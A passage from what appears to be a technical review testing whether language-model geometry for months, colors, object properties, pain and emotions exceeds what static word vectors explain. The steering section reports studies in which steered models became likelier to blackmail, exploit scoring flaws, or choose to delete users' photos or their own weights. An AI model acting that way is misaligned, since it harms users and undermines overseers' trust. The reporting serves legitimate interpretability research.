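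With 1,000 such words spread evenly over the year, the yearly wave has an eigenvalue of about 0.32 × 1,000/2 = 160. The block of twelve months can account for only about 0.32 × 12/2 = 1.9 of that, so erasing the block barely changes the wave. Adding more seasonal words raises the eigenvalue without enlarging the erased block.

The argument builds on earlier work about word-vector analogies, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", which lands near "queen". In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) modeled each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, that independently affect which words appear near it. Each attribute influences so many words that pairs like "king" and "queen" contribute little to its eigenvector. When they removed the co-occurrences of the word pairs that define each type of analogy from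 Wikipedia counts, accuracy hardly fell.

The model also explains why the invented cities of Avery and colleagues needed direct co-occurrences, because the artificial language had no regional vocabulary to take their place, just as the number words could not stand in for seasonal ones. Karkada and colleagues suggest that their argument applies to geography in real text, but they ran the ablation only on months, so the equivalent test for city names would still be useful.

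### Context and other routes to a circle

The proofs cover only word embeddings. They assume for convenience that $M^\star$ has no negative eigenvalues, although about half of the eigenvalues for Wikipedia are negative. A weaker assumption preserves the wave shapes, but the predictions usually get only the relative sizes of the waves right. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) develops a related theory for next-token prediction, in which concepts emerge as principal components of the training data's statistics. Neither theory explains how a language model adjusts a word's vector to its context.

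The static vector for "May" mixes the month with the verb in "it may rain", which pulls it away from the circle of months. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma the month name alone, May stayed out of place through all the layers. When they used the prompt "The month of the year is May", it moved toward its proper place through the layers. The improvement comes from using context to settle which meaning applies, which a fixed vector cannot do. Storan and colleagues separated the month from the verb before counting, and their static vectors then formed a circle that included May. Entity vectors had a similar effect for places with ambiguous names.

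The circle also depends on the network's training task and the length of its vectors. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, on records of which of 10,000 words appeared in chunks of Wikipedia text. Under strong compression, the months formed a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" in the directions of the months they occur with. This arrangement saves space because the presence of "December" helps the network reconstruct "Christmas". As the researchers lengthened the compressed vectors, each month moved toward its own direction and the circle faded, although the text had not changed. Word embeddings are different because they are trained to reproduce the co-occurrences themselves.

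Circles and maps can also arise without helpful co-occurrences. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the compass direction between pairs of the 1,000 largest US cities, for example that Seattle is northwest of Denver. Each pair appeared only once, so pair frequency carried no information about distance. A linear probe on the network's city vectors still predicted the coordinates of cities outside the probe's training set with an R² of 0.98. Removing the coordinate directions cut the network's accuracy from 98% to 22%, about the same as guessing among four quadrants. Keeping only those directions left it at 93%. Networks trained to add numbers on a clock face develop circles, also because the task requires the positions.

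The two origins can produce similar plots. To distinguish them, Prieto and colleagues propose checking whether an arrangement matches word co-occurrence patterns, as the month circle does. In a language model, both origins may contribute to the same arrangement, since a circle learned from co-occurrence would be useful for working out which month comes five months after November.

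## Color and other perceived properties

Writers rarely state how similar orange looks to red, though they often state where a city is or when a person died. Color scientists have measured such similarities, so researchers can use color to test whether text contains the structure of something people perceive. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of this kind in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* and, unlike Gurnee and Tegmark, included co-occurrence baselines from the start.

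### Color chips and color words

The test uses the 330 chips of the Munsell chart, a standard set of color samples, and the names that 51 people gave them. Each chip has a position in CIELAB, a color space with one axis for lightness, one from green to red and one from blue to yellow. Its designers spaced the colors so that equal distances correspond to roughly equal perceived differences.

Abdou and colleagues kept the 18 names that people used at least 100 times, including "red", "blue", "turquoise" and "maroon". They placed each name in CIELAB at the average position of the chips that people gave that name. They then took vectors for the names from BERT, RoBERTa and a similar model, ELECTRA. They gave the models each name alone, in random sentences, and in controlled contexts that limited how much the surrounding sentences varied. The baselines were fastText and three versions of PMI vectors.

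### Comparing similarities

Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares two spaces without training a probe. It starts with a table for each space that gives the similarity of every pair of names. For word vectors, Abdou and colleagues used the correlation between the two vectors' entries. For CIELAB, they converted the distance *d* between two colors into a similarity:

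$$\mathrm{sim} = e^{-0.001\,d^2}$$

They then compared the two tables using Kendall's τ, which depends only on the order of the entries. If red is closer to orange than to blue in CIELAB, the two tables agree when the word vector for "red" is also more similar to that for "orange" than to that for "blue". Kendall's τ is the share of such comparisons on which the tables agree minus the share on which they disagree. A τ of 0.24 means agreement on 62% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

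The conversion formula is meant to reflect the idea that beyond a certain distance, two colors just look different, and more distance doesn't make them look more different. But the formula never changes the order of the distances, so it cannot affect τ, which still gives a pair of distant colors as much weight as a pair of close ones.

The table gives the score of each language model's best layer, with the average over all layers in brackets. These scores are for color names placed in controlled contexts. The last column comes from a second test, a linear mapping from word vectors to CIELAB.

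| Representation | Similarity (τ) | Linear mapping |
|---|---|---|
| PMI, three versions | 0.11, 0.14, 0.17 | 0.70, 0.71, 0.72* |
| fastText | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| BERT | 0.24 (0.19) | 0.76 (0.75) |
| RoBERTa | 0.19 (0.14) | 0.77 (0.76) |
| ELECTRA | 0.23 (0.16) | 0.78 (0.76) |

*Each column lists the PMI scores from lowest to highest.

The similarity scores don't show that the language models represent color better than static vectors do. BERT scores only 0.01 higher than fastText, ELECTRA scores the same as fastText, and RoBERTa scores lower. BERT's lead over the best PMI vectors is larger, at 0.07, but 18 names make only 153 pairs. With that many pairs, chance would give τ a standard deviation of about 0.05 if the pairs were independent, which they aren't, because many of them share a name.

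The comparison also favors the language models, because each is scored at its best layer while fastText has only one score. Averaged over layers, all three models score below fastText. The best layer can be misleading. RoBERTa has the highest similarity score in the study, 0.33, when the names are presented alone, but its average over layers in that condition is 0.02. Four smaller versions of BERT scored between 0.08 and 0.16 at their best layers, so none matched the best PMI vectors. Their scores tended to rise with size, which suggests that larger models might score higher than those vectors.

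How well a color name's vector matched its color depended partly on how people use the word. Names that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", matched less well, and names that modify a wide variety of nouns matched better. Appearing in statements like "The banana is yellow" gave no measurable advantage. This roughly fits the idea that the color structure came from many loose associations instead of explicit statements about color, although the analysis covered only 18 names.

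### A mapping that random vectors could learn

The language models lead more consistently on the linear mapping, and their lead doesn't depend on picking the best layer. This test trains a regression to predict each chip's CIELAB position and scores it on held-out chips. The reported score is selectivity, the share of variance explained minus the share explained after randomly shuffling the chips' CIELAB positions.

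A chip has no word vector of its own, so Abdou and colleagues gave it a weighted average of the vectors of its names. If 40 people call a chip "blue" and 11 call it "turquoise", its vector is 78% "blue" and 22% "turquoise". Write $e_t$ for the vector of name *t* and $p_{ct}$ for the share of chip *c*'s names that are *t*. A linear mapping *W* then predicts

$$\hat y_c = \Big(\sum_t p_{ct}\,e_t\Big)W = \sum_t p_{ct}\,(e_t W)$$

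The prediction for the chip is an average of 18 points $e_tW$, one for each name, weighted by how people named the chip. If the 18 vectors are linearly independent, as random vectors with hundreds of entries almost certainly are, $W$ can map each name to any point in CIELAB. The regression can learn from the training chips where "blue" and "turquoise" belong and place a new chip between them according to what people called it, even if the vector for "blue" contains no information about blue.

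Swapping the chips' positions doesn't rule this out. It breaks the link between what people call a chip and what color it is, so the regression fails on the swapped chips whether the word vectors are informative or random. High selectivity shows that names predict colors, a link that comes from how the 51 people named the chips. A better control would give each name a random vector and repeat the whole test.

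This argument is based on the design rather than on a rerun with random vectors, but some of the published results fit it. When BERT received the names alone, their vectors no longer reflected color similarity (the similarity score averaged only 0.01 over the layers), yet the mapping score still averaged 0.73, slightly above fastText's. Predictions were also worse for chips that people usually call "green" or "blue". Each of these names covers a large area of the chart, and two chips that everyone calls "green" have exactly the same vector.

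The models' lead of 0.04 to 0.08 over the baselines could still reflect a better arrangement of the names, because the regression penalizes large weights and so fits some arrangements more easily than others. It could also reflect the length or scale of the vectors, and the test can't distinguish these explanations.

### Rotating the colors

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether language models can use the relations between colors. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 a list of color names with their RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue in each color, and asked them to name the color for a new code. Each prompt contained the three primary colors, the three secondary colors and 57 others from one region of the color space, such as shades of red. The test colors, such as navy blue, came from other regions.

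Web pages contain many tables of RGB codes, so a model could succeed by recalling them. Patel and Pavlick therefore rotated all the codes around a fixed axis, which gave "red" the wrong code but kept the distances between colors the same. In a third version, they assigned names to codes at random. They applied the same changes to compass directions, which they represented as a grid of zeros with a single 1. After seeing examples such as "north" and "east", the model had to name "south" and "west".

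The table gives the accuracy of GPT-3, the only model that did well.

| Task | Original | Rotated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colors, first answer | 23% | 21% | 11% |
| Colors, any of three answers | 34% | 36% | 13% |
| Directions, first answer | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Directions, any of three answers | 60% | 61% | 9% |

GPT-3 did about as well in the rotated worlds as in the original one, so it was not just recalling codes. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, likewise argues that the result would be very hard to explain with a look-up table.

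The rotation doesn't rule out word co-occurrence, because "navy" appears near the same words whatever code the prompt gives it. Patel and Pavlick's only baselines pick words at random. A co-occurrence baseline could fit a linear map from the static vectors of the example names to their codes, predict a code for every other color name, and answer with the name whose prediction is closest to the test code. If the colors rotate, the fitted map rotates with them, so this method would score the same in the original and rotated worlds and fail in the random one. GPT-3's results follow the same pattern. Even if GPT-3 relied on co-occurrence, it would still have to work out the mapping from the examples in its prompt, which static vectors can't do alone.

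The scoring was also lenient. An answer counted as correct if it was any part of the true name, so "blue" was right for "navy blue", and every prompt included a code for blue. A model could therefore get some answers right by copying the name of the nearest code in the prompt, even in the rotated worlds. Patel and Pavlick found the same trends, at lower accuracy, when they required the full name, so copying cannot be the whole explanation.

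### Colors that appear together in photographs

Co-occurrence statistics exist for colors as well as words. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that models trained on different kinds of data are converging on the same statistical picture of the world, with color as a case study. They sampled pixels from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and counted how often each pair of colors appeared within four pixels of each other. They converted the counts to PMI values and used multidimensional scaling to arrange the colors in three dimensions, with high-PMI pairs close together. The arrangement looks roughly like CIELAB.

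For language, they put 20 color words into short sentences such as "This color is red" and took vectors from RoBERTa and from SimCSE, a sentence-embedding model. Scaling again produced an arrangement roughly like CIELAB. They avoided Abdou and colleagues' regression because it "easily overfits" with so few words.

This paper is often a convenient citation for the idea that color structure comes from co-occurrence, but it tests that idea only for images. For text, it uses only vectors from language models, with no counts, PMI values or static embeddings. The researchers also judged the match by eye, without a score, after rotating, scaling and flipping the pictures to fit CIELAB.

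Neighboring pixels usually belong to the same surface and so have similar colors, which makes the image result less surprising. Words for similar colors have no such reason to appear side by side, and "black" and "white" often appear together although they are at opposite ends of the lightness axis. A text baseline therefore has to compare the other words that color terms appear with, as PMI vectors and fastText do.

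### Color in newer models

*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) studied color descriptions in several languages using five open text-only models: two sizes of Gemma 2, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. It compared the similarities between descriptions with the similarities between the colors, scoring a perfect match as 1. On samples of 122 English descriptions, the models' best layers averaged only 0.20 to 0.26, and their last layers 0.08 to 0.17.

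The study has no PMI or word2vec baseline, but layer 0 is close to one because it consists of static embeddings, the model's input vectors averaged over the description. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, layer 0 gave the best match for color similarity, and the later layers mostly lowered the score. By contrast, Llama-2's layers added most of its advantage over static vectors for places and dates.

Although the similarities matched best at layer 0, a linear probe on Mistral's sixth layer sorted descriptions into warm and cool colors with 96.7% accuracy, so the later layers don't necessarily lose the information. That accuracy isn't evidence of anything beyond word associations, because about 62% of the plain English descriptions contain a basic color word, and a list of warm and cool words would sort many of them correctly.

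Descriptions with a basic color word, such as "bright red", also matched much better than those without one, such as "dull teal" (0.31 to 0.41 at the best layer, compared with 0.07 to 0.10). The same researchers had found a similar drop for subjective and abstract descriptions in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (2023). Part of the match may come from shared words. "Dark green" and "light green" would have similar average vectors even if the vector for "green" were random, because both contain that word. As with the Munsell chips, giving every word a fixed random vector would show how much of the score shared words explain.

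Models that learn from images may still be influenced by color words. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that 100 evenly spaced hues formed a closed loop in a model's activations, but the hues people call "green" were bunched together. Abdou and colleagues ran preliminary tests on two early models that learned from text and either images or video, and found no major differences from the text-only models.

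### Size, danger and temperature

Color is an awkward property for static vectors because it has three dimensions and few common names. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features from word embeddings*, tested properties that vary along a single scale, such as size. To build that scale, they subtracted each of the GloVe vectors for "small", "little" and "tiny" from each of those for "large", "big" and "huge", and averaged the nine differences. They then ranked animals by how far their vectors extended in the direction of that average.

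As in Gatti and colleagues' comparison of cities with the compass points, the direction comes from the words for the ends of the scale, not from labeled examples. Both ends are necessary, since projecting onto only one gave a median correlation of 0.06 with human ratings. Subtracting one end from the other probably helps by canceling what "big" and "small" have in common.

Grand and colleagues tested 52 category-property pairs, each against the average ratings of about 25 people. The median correlation was 0.47. Disagreement among the raters explains little of the shortfall from a perfect correlation, because the median correlation between the averages of two halves of the raters was 0.94. The results for some physical properties varied widely.

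| Property | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Size | Mythological creatures 0.70, animals 0.67, US states 0.35, cities 0.14 |
| Danger | Weather 0.79, mythological creatures 0.72, cities 0.71, animals 0.60, professions 0.45, sports 0.38 |
| Temperature | US states 0.57, weather 0.47 |
| Wetness | Animals 0.79, weather 0.51 |
| Weight | Animals 0.07 |

The gap between size and weight is odd, because large animals are usually heavy. The vectors contain information that would help predict an animal's weight, but the weight scale does not capture it, perhaps because "heavy" and "light" have so many other uses. City size may be a similar case, since Liétard and colleagues' linear probe predicted city populations better from word2vec than from language models. The correlations with these scales are therefore closer to a lower bound on the information in static vectors than to a measurement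 of it.

Grand and colleagues applied the method to other vectors. The median correlation was 0.42 for BERT, 0.41 for fastText, 0.33 for word2vec and 0.26 for ELMo, an older language model. The 95% interval for GloVe's median runs from 0.38 to 0.55, so GloVe was not reliably better than BERT, but neither BERT nor ELMo improved on it. A scale for size or danger found in a newer model's activations would need higher correlations than these to be evidence that the model has learned more than word associations.

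## Pain and emotion

Grand and colleagues built scales for size and danger by subtracting one group of word vectors from another. Two studies used much the same arithmetic on language models' activations to look for feelings. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) reports a direction for pain in 25 open models. *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports directions for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both studies report that adding these directions to the activations changes what the model does, though neither claims that a model consciously feels anything.

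### Building a pain direction

Tagliabue and colleagues wrote 200 short first-person sentences, each followed by "I feel:". Half describe pain, defined broadly to include physical pain ("The knife slices into my finger"), grief, humiliation, being forced to act against one's values, and repeated failure. The other half are controls that each share something with pain: fear ("The footsteps behind me get closer"), negative emotions such as anger, bad news about the world, bodily sensations that don't hurt, and neutral statements with the same form. The controls were meant to stop the direction from picking up threat, bodies or bad news in general.

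The direction is a difference of means. Let $h_s$ be the activation at the final colon for sentence *s*, *P* the set of pain sentences and *C* the set of controls:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{s\in P} h_s \;-\; \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{s\in C} h_s, \qquad \hat v \;\propto\; v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}(u_i^\top v)\,u_i$$

The second step removes noise. The vectors $u_i$ are the strongest patterns of variation among the controls, enough of them to explain half of the controls' variance. Whatever *v* shares with them is unlikely to be about pain. A new sentence's pain score is the dot product of $\hat v$ with the sentence's activation.

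The colon is a favorable place to measure because the next word should name the feeling. In a check on three of the models, all three continued every physical-pain sentence with "Pain". A high score at the colon may therefore partly reflect the word the model is about to produce.

### Pain sentences in word vectors

Barenholtz repeated the procedure on the same sentences, using averaged word vectors instead of activations. The table gives the AUC on held-out sentences for the natural set described above and a second set written to a rigid template. The keyword scores come from an independent review of the pain study. That review tested several classifiers based on surface features and concluded that the separation isn't lexical.

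| Representation | Natural sentences | Templated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Best keyword classifier | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| GloVe | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| word2vec | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| fastText | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 25 language models | 0.91–1.00 | 0.85–0.94 |

Word vectors close about half the gap between keyword classifiers and language models, so the review's conclusion holds only for surface features. A keyword classifier treats "slices" and "stabs" as unrelated, but their word vectors are similar.

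The language models are still clearly better than the word vectors. Their median AUC on the natural sentences is 0.98, so a control outscores a pain sentence in about one pair in 50, compared with one in seven or eight for the word vectors. Choosing the best of many layers gives the models a small advantage, but probably not enough to explain the whole gap. Models with 2 billion parameters did about as well as those with 72 billion. Tagliabue and colleagues infer that models learn the direction easily during pretraining.

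The difference is larger for intense positive experiences, which the direction was not built to exclude. The direction from word vectors barely separates pain from these experiences (AUC 0.66 to 0.71), although it separates pain from everyday statements (0.82 to 0.88). With the templated sentences, it separates pain from neither (0.44 to 0.60). The language models' directions separate pain from both in every model. The word vectors probably fail partly because three of the five control categories are unpleasant, so subtracting them removes much of the difference between pleasant and unpleasant and leaves a direction that responds partly to intensity.

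Tagliabue and colleagues also wrote descriptions of injuries that are explicitly painless. These scored well below real pain in both the language models and word vectors. On a scale where pain sentences average about 0.7 and controls about −0.7, the painless injuries scored −0.4 to 0.3 in the language models and −0.67 to −0.07 in the word vectors. Averaged word vectors cannot represent what a negation applies to, so their lower scores presumably come from the words used to describe numbness. A low score on these sentences is therefore weak evidence that a model represents the injury as painless.

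### Why pain and fear look unrelated

The pain direction has a low cosine with other negative directions, averaging 0.12 with fear and 0.21 with negative emotion across the models. This was the first argument that it represents pain rather than distress in general. But the direction is computed by subtracting the average of the controls, which include fear and negative emotion, so most of what pain shares with them is removed before the cosine is measured.

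An idealized example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that distress adds a vector *d* to the activation of a neutral sentence. Pain sentences add *d* and a vector *p* of their own. Fear adds *d* and *f*, negative emotion *d* and *e*, bad news *d* and *w*, and harmless bodily sensations only *b*. All these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Measured from neutral sentences, the pain direction is *d* + *p* and the fear direction is *d* + *f*, which gives a cosine of 0.5. Measured from the average of the five control categories, the pain direction becomes

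$$0.4\,d + p - 0.2\,(f + e + w + b)$$

and its cosine with the same fear direction drops to 0.12, although the pain sentences contain as much distress as before. Now remove *p*, so that pain sentences contain nothing but general distress. The cosine is still only 0.25. A low cosine computed this way is therefore no evidence that pain has a component of its own.

In a later version of their paper, Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledged the problem and rebuilt every direction from the same neutral sentences. The table compares the cosines from the original method with those from the neutral baseline.

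| Representation | Fear, original / neutral | Negative emotion, original / neutral | Sadness, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.05 / 0.61 | 0.23 / 0.76 | 0.19 |
| word2vec | 0.03 / 0.54 | 0.19 / 0.71 | 0.10 |
| fastText | −0.01 / 0.61 | 0.14 / 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Language models | 0.12 / 0.58 | 0.21 / 0.77 | 0.38 |

Word vectors reproduce the pattern for fear and negative emotion almost exactly, but sadness overlaps with pain much more in the language models than in the word vectors. It's unclear whether this favors the pain claim. Grief and rejection are sad, so a good representation of psychological pain should overlap with sadness, but the overlap also makes the direction less specific to pain.

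### Who is being hurt

Tagliabue and colleagues replied to the word-vector objection in October 2026 after rerunning the test themselves. Their AUCs on the natural sentences, 0.84 to 0.88, nearly matched Barenholtz's, but they argued that scoring this well only requires telling two sets of sentences apart by meaning. They wrote that if word statistics explained the pain direction, word vectors should also reproduce its other properties.

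The natural and templated sentences give similar directions in the language models (cosine 0.61), but not in the word vectors (0.14 to 0.30). The language models' scores also depend on whose pain is described. Rewriting the natural pain sentences in the third person lowered their average score from 0.84 to −0.07. In the word vectors, the same rewriting raised the score for both versions of GloVe, hardly changed it for word2vec, and lowered it from 0.68 to 0.29 for fastText.

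The largest test used 420 short conversations. In some the user mistreats the model, for example by insulting it or repeatedly rejecting its work. In others the user describes their own suffering, and the rest are neutral. The researchers scored each conversation at the point where the model was about to reply. The table gives average scores in standard deviations.

| Representation | Harm to the model | User suffering | Neutral |
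|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.43 | −0.60 | −0.35 |
| GloVe, 300 numbers | 0.18 | −0.12 | −0.27 |
| word2vec | 0.17 | 0.01 | −0.37 |
| fastText | 0.04 | 0.48 | −0.58 |

Harm to the model scored higher than user suffering in all 25 language models. In the word vectors, the gap was much smaller or, in fastText, reversed. The language models have an advantage here over averaged vectors, which combine everyone's words and lose the information about who is hurting whom.

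The researchers conclude that statistical correlations between words alone cannot account for the gap. Their test supports only the narrower conclusion that averages of fixed vectors cannot account for it. The way people reply to remarks also follows statistical patterns in text. Someone who has just been insulted may well reply with hurt, while someone who hears about a friend's kidney stone usually replies with sympathy. A system that had learned these patterns could show the same gap without any representation of itself.

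Some of the follow-up experiments fit this explanation. When the researchers had the assistant mistreat the user, with the user about to reply, the gap hardly changed (0.98, compared with 1.07). It also remained when they introduced the next speaker as Marie Curie or a talking teapot. When they presented each conversation as a line between two characters in a book, which made the model neither the target nor the next speaker, the gap in the unstandardized scores shrank to about a fifth of its size. Tagliabue and colleagues say these results are consistent with a direction that tracks whoever speaks next, but they don't consider them conclusive because the models may not have fully adopted the assigned characters.

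The researchers also tried to change only the target of the harm. They took 60 conversations in which the user insults or belittles the model and redirected the words at the user, so that "You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot". The pain score fell from 0.58 to 0.12 for insults, from 0.70 to 0.19 for denials of personhood, and from 0.25 to −0.15 for harsh criticism. In the 41 of 60 pairs where only the target changed, the score fell by an average of 0.39.

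The vocabulary about suffering is the same in both versions, so it does not easily explain this result. The change of pronoun may still matter. Praise, compassion and validation addressed to the model scored −0.03 on average, about 0.3 above the neutral conversations, so being addressed at all seems to raise the score. Running the word vectors on the 60 pairs would show how much of the drop comes from swapping "you" for "I".

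### Stories that never name the emotion

The emotion study guarded against lexical explanations in a different way, by instructing Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about emotions without using the emotion word or a direct synonym. The model wrote 12 stories for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, 205,200 in all. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each story from the 50th token on. To get each emotion's vector, they took the mean over its stories, subtracted the mean over all emotions, and removed the main patterns of variation found in neutral dialogues.

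The ban removes a word but leaves the other words that often appear near it. Barenholtz points to one of the study's own examples for "desperate", in which a man has lost his job, his wife has left him and he is about to be arrested. The story never uses "desperate", but the word often appears in text near the words that describe these misfortunes. Even if a 200-word story used "desperate" once, that word would contribute only a two-hundredth of the average vector. Similarly, when Karkada and colleagues erased the direct co-occurrences between months, information about the months survived because so many other words were still associated with the season.

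Sofroniew and colleagues did not release their stories, so Barenholtz used a replication corpus that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote from the same prompt for 12 emotions. Filtering had removed 493 of the 1,300 generated texts, almost all because they named an emotion, which left 709 stories and 98 neutral dialogues. Barenholtz built a direction for each emotion from averaged word vectors and tested the directions on 188 stories on held-out topics. He also tried directions built from the vectors of the 12 emotion words alone. Accuracy is the share of stories assigned to the right emotion.

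| Vectors | AUC, from stories | Accuracy, from stories | AUC, from the word | Accuracy, from the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.84 | 41% | 0.75 | 28% |
| word2vec | 0.87 | 48% | 0.78 | 33% |
| fastText | 0.88 | 51% | 0.80 | 31% |

Guessing uniformly would be right 8.3% of the time, and always choosing the most common emotion would be right 11.2% of the time. The vector for a forbidden word is therefore enough to recognize many of the stories written to avoid it. It accounts for at least three quarters of the improvement over chance in AUC, but only a little over half of the improvement in accuracy.

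The result also holds for text that people wrote without such a ban. Word vectors reached an average AUC of 0.79 to 0.82 on GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labeled with 27 emotions. Barenholtz then removed every comment that contained an emotion word, a synonym or a related form, about a quarter of the total, and the AUC fell by only about 0.01.

These results undermine the ban as a control, but they don't measure what Claude adds, because the rerun has no score for a language model on the same stories. A small model's stories may also use more stereotyped vocabulary than Claude's, which would help the word vectors.

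### Pleasant, unpleasant, calm and excited

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) comes closer to the missing comparison. Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories to the original design, then ran them through Gemma 2 27B, a Google model not trained as an assistant. As a baseline, he took Gemma's input vectors for the same stories, before any layer had processed them, and averaged them.

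The original study found that the strongest pattern among Claude's emotion vectors matches human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is), with a correlation of 0.81, and that the second strongest matches ratings of arousal (how activated or calm it is), with a correlation of 0.66. Gemma's correlations were 0.72 and 0.67 at layer 31 of 46, compared with 0.48 and 0.18 in the input vectors. Much of the other structure was already present in the input vectors. "Afraid" and "scared", for example, had a cosine of 0.96 there and 0.99 at layer 31. The full table of similarities between emotions in the input vectors correlated at 0.88 with the table from layer 31, and the table after the first few layers correlated with it about as well.

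Arousal is therefore the best candidate for something the layers add, and Hollowell concludes that the network has to construct it. But the evidence is less stable for arousal than for valence. With random sets of 27 emotions instead of all 171, the median correlation for arousal fell to 0.43, so he does not count that part of the original result as replicated.

The choice of stories can also affect the correlations. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) tested two smaller open models, Gemma 4 and Apertus, on stories written by each. Valence correlations peaked at 0.72 to 0.83 whichever model had written the stories. For arousal, both models reached over 0.40 on Gemma 4's stories but no more than 0.21 on Apertus's. If one corpus contains clearer cues to arousal than another, a baseline needs to be tested on exactly the same stories as the model.

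The input vectors may still contain information about arousal even if the correlation with the second-strongest pattern is low. That information may be spread over weaker patterns, where a trained probe could find it. Earlier researchers had recovered human arousal ratings from static vectors this way, even though arousal was not among the strongest patterns.

### Changing one detail

Sofroniew and colleagues also used graded scenarios, in which one quantity changes but the wording otherwise stays almost the same. Averaged word vectors are almost useless here. For example, a lost hiker might have two or nine bottles of water, or be two or nine miles from the nearest road. The hiker's situation should be less frightening with more water but more frightening with more miles to walk. Replacing "two" with "nine" shifts the average vector in the same direction in both stories, so a fear direction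 that ranks the two versions of one story correctly must rank those of the other incorrectly.

To move its fear score correctly in both stories, a model would have to combine the number with what the number measures. That would rule out the averaged baseline, but not a system that had learned phrases such as "only two bottles left". These scenarios therefore work best when they pair a quantity with a setting that the training text is unlikely to contain.

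### Steering

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to a model's activations while it generates text. Van der Ben and colleagues report that steering in the emotion study changed Claude's preferences and made it more likely to blackmail people and to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored. Static vectors produce no behavior, so they cannot serve as a direct baseline for these effects.

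Tagliabue and colleagues steered all 25 models with the pain direction while the models continued neutral sentences, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer. As the strength increased, the text went from vague discomfort to statements of worthlessness and failure, and then to repetition or nonsense. Words for bodily pain were rare. Part of this effect could come directly from vocabulary, since the pain direction raises the probability of words such as "hurt", "shame" and "worthless". In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) propose that emotional steering in general works by changing the probabilities of particular words.

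The button experiments are harder to explain this way, because the answers were neutral names such as "guitar" and "piano". The researchers used Qwen 2.5 32B after training it to stop deflecting questions about its own states. Each row below gives the share of trials in which the model chose the first option. Random, fear and sadness vectors of the same length served as controls.

| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
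|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete the user's photos, or their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Send a false answer, or an accurate one | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The pain direction clearly affects these choices, but not as pain would be expected to. When one button offered relief from pain and the other did nothing, steering lowered the share of trials in which the model chose relief from 86% to 56%. When the researchers asked which button was better and which was worse, the steered model named the harmful one both times on 52% of prompts, so they don't interpret its choices as a preference for harm.

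These answers suggest that the added vector may draw the model toward whichever description has more distressing associations. The sadness results complicate this explanation, because steering with sadness often led the model to delete photos instead of spam, but rarely to delete photos instead of turning on a lamp. A more direct test would split the pain direction into the part that static vectors can predict and the remainder, then steer with each separately.

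The effect also depends on a narrow range of steering strengths. At half the strength, most choices stayed close to normal, and at one and a half times the strength, they depended on which button came first. Without steering, the model never chose to delete the photos in 560 trials that followed real insults, gaslighting or dismissals, although such conversations raise the pain score. Removing the pain direction did not noticeably change how 24 of the 25 models responded to mistreatment. This is weak evidence that the direction is unimportant, because the models' normal replies showed no distress that removing it could have reduced.

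## Graphs described only in the prompt

If the words in a prompt are unrelated in ordinary text, static word vectors cannot explain a structure that appears among their activations, so the baseline has to come from the prompt's own co-occurrence statistics. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) created such a case with Llama-3.1-8B in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"). Their prompt conveyed a grid of 16 unrelated words only through the order of the words, and the model's activations for those words came to form that grid.

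### Sixteen words on a grid

Park and colleagues placed common words such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math" at random on a 4-by-4 grid. A random walk starts at one word and moves one square up, down, left or right at each step. The prompt is the list of words visited, which might begin "apple bird milk sand sun". After each word, the model should predict one of that word's neighbors on the grid, and its accuracy is the total probability it gives to them.

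To see how the model represented the words, the researchers averaged each word's activations over its recent appearances. They plotted the 16 averages along their first two principal components, the directions in which the averages vary most. As the walk grew longer, the plot came to look like the grid. When the prompts came from rings or hexagonal lattices, the plots showed those shapes too.

The researchers measured the match with Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the average activations of neighboring words:

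$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\|h_i - h_j\|^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average activation for word *i*, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbors and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbors have similar activations. It would also be zero if all the words had the same activation, but the plots show that they don't.

Energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first reorganizes its representations to match the graph, which "allows the model to perform well" on the task.

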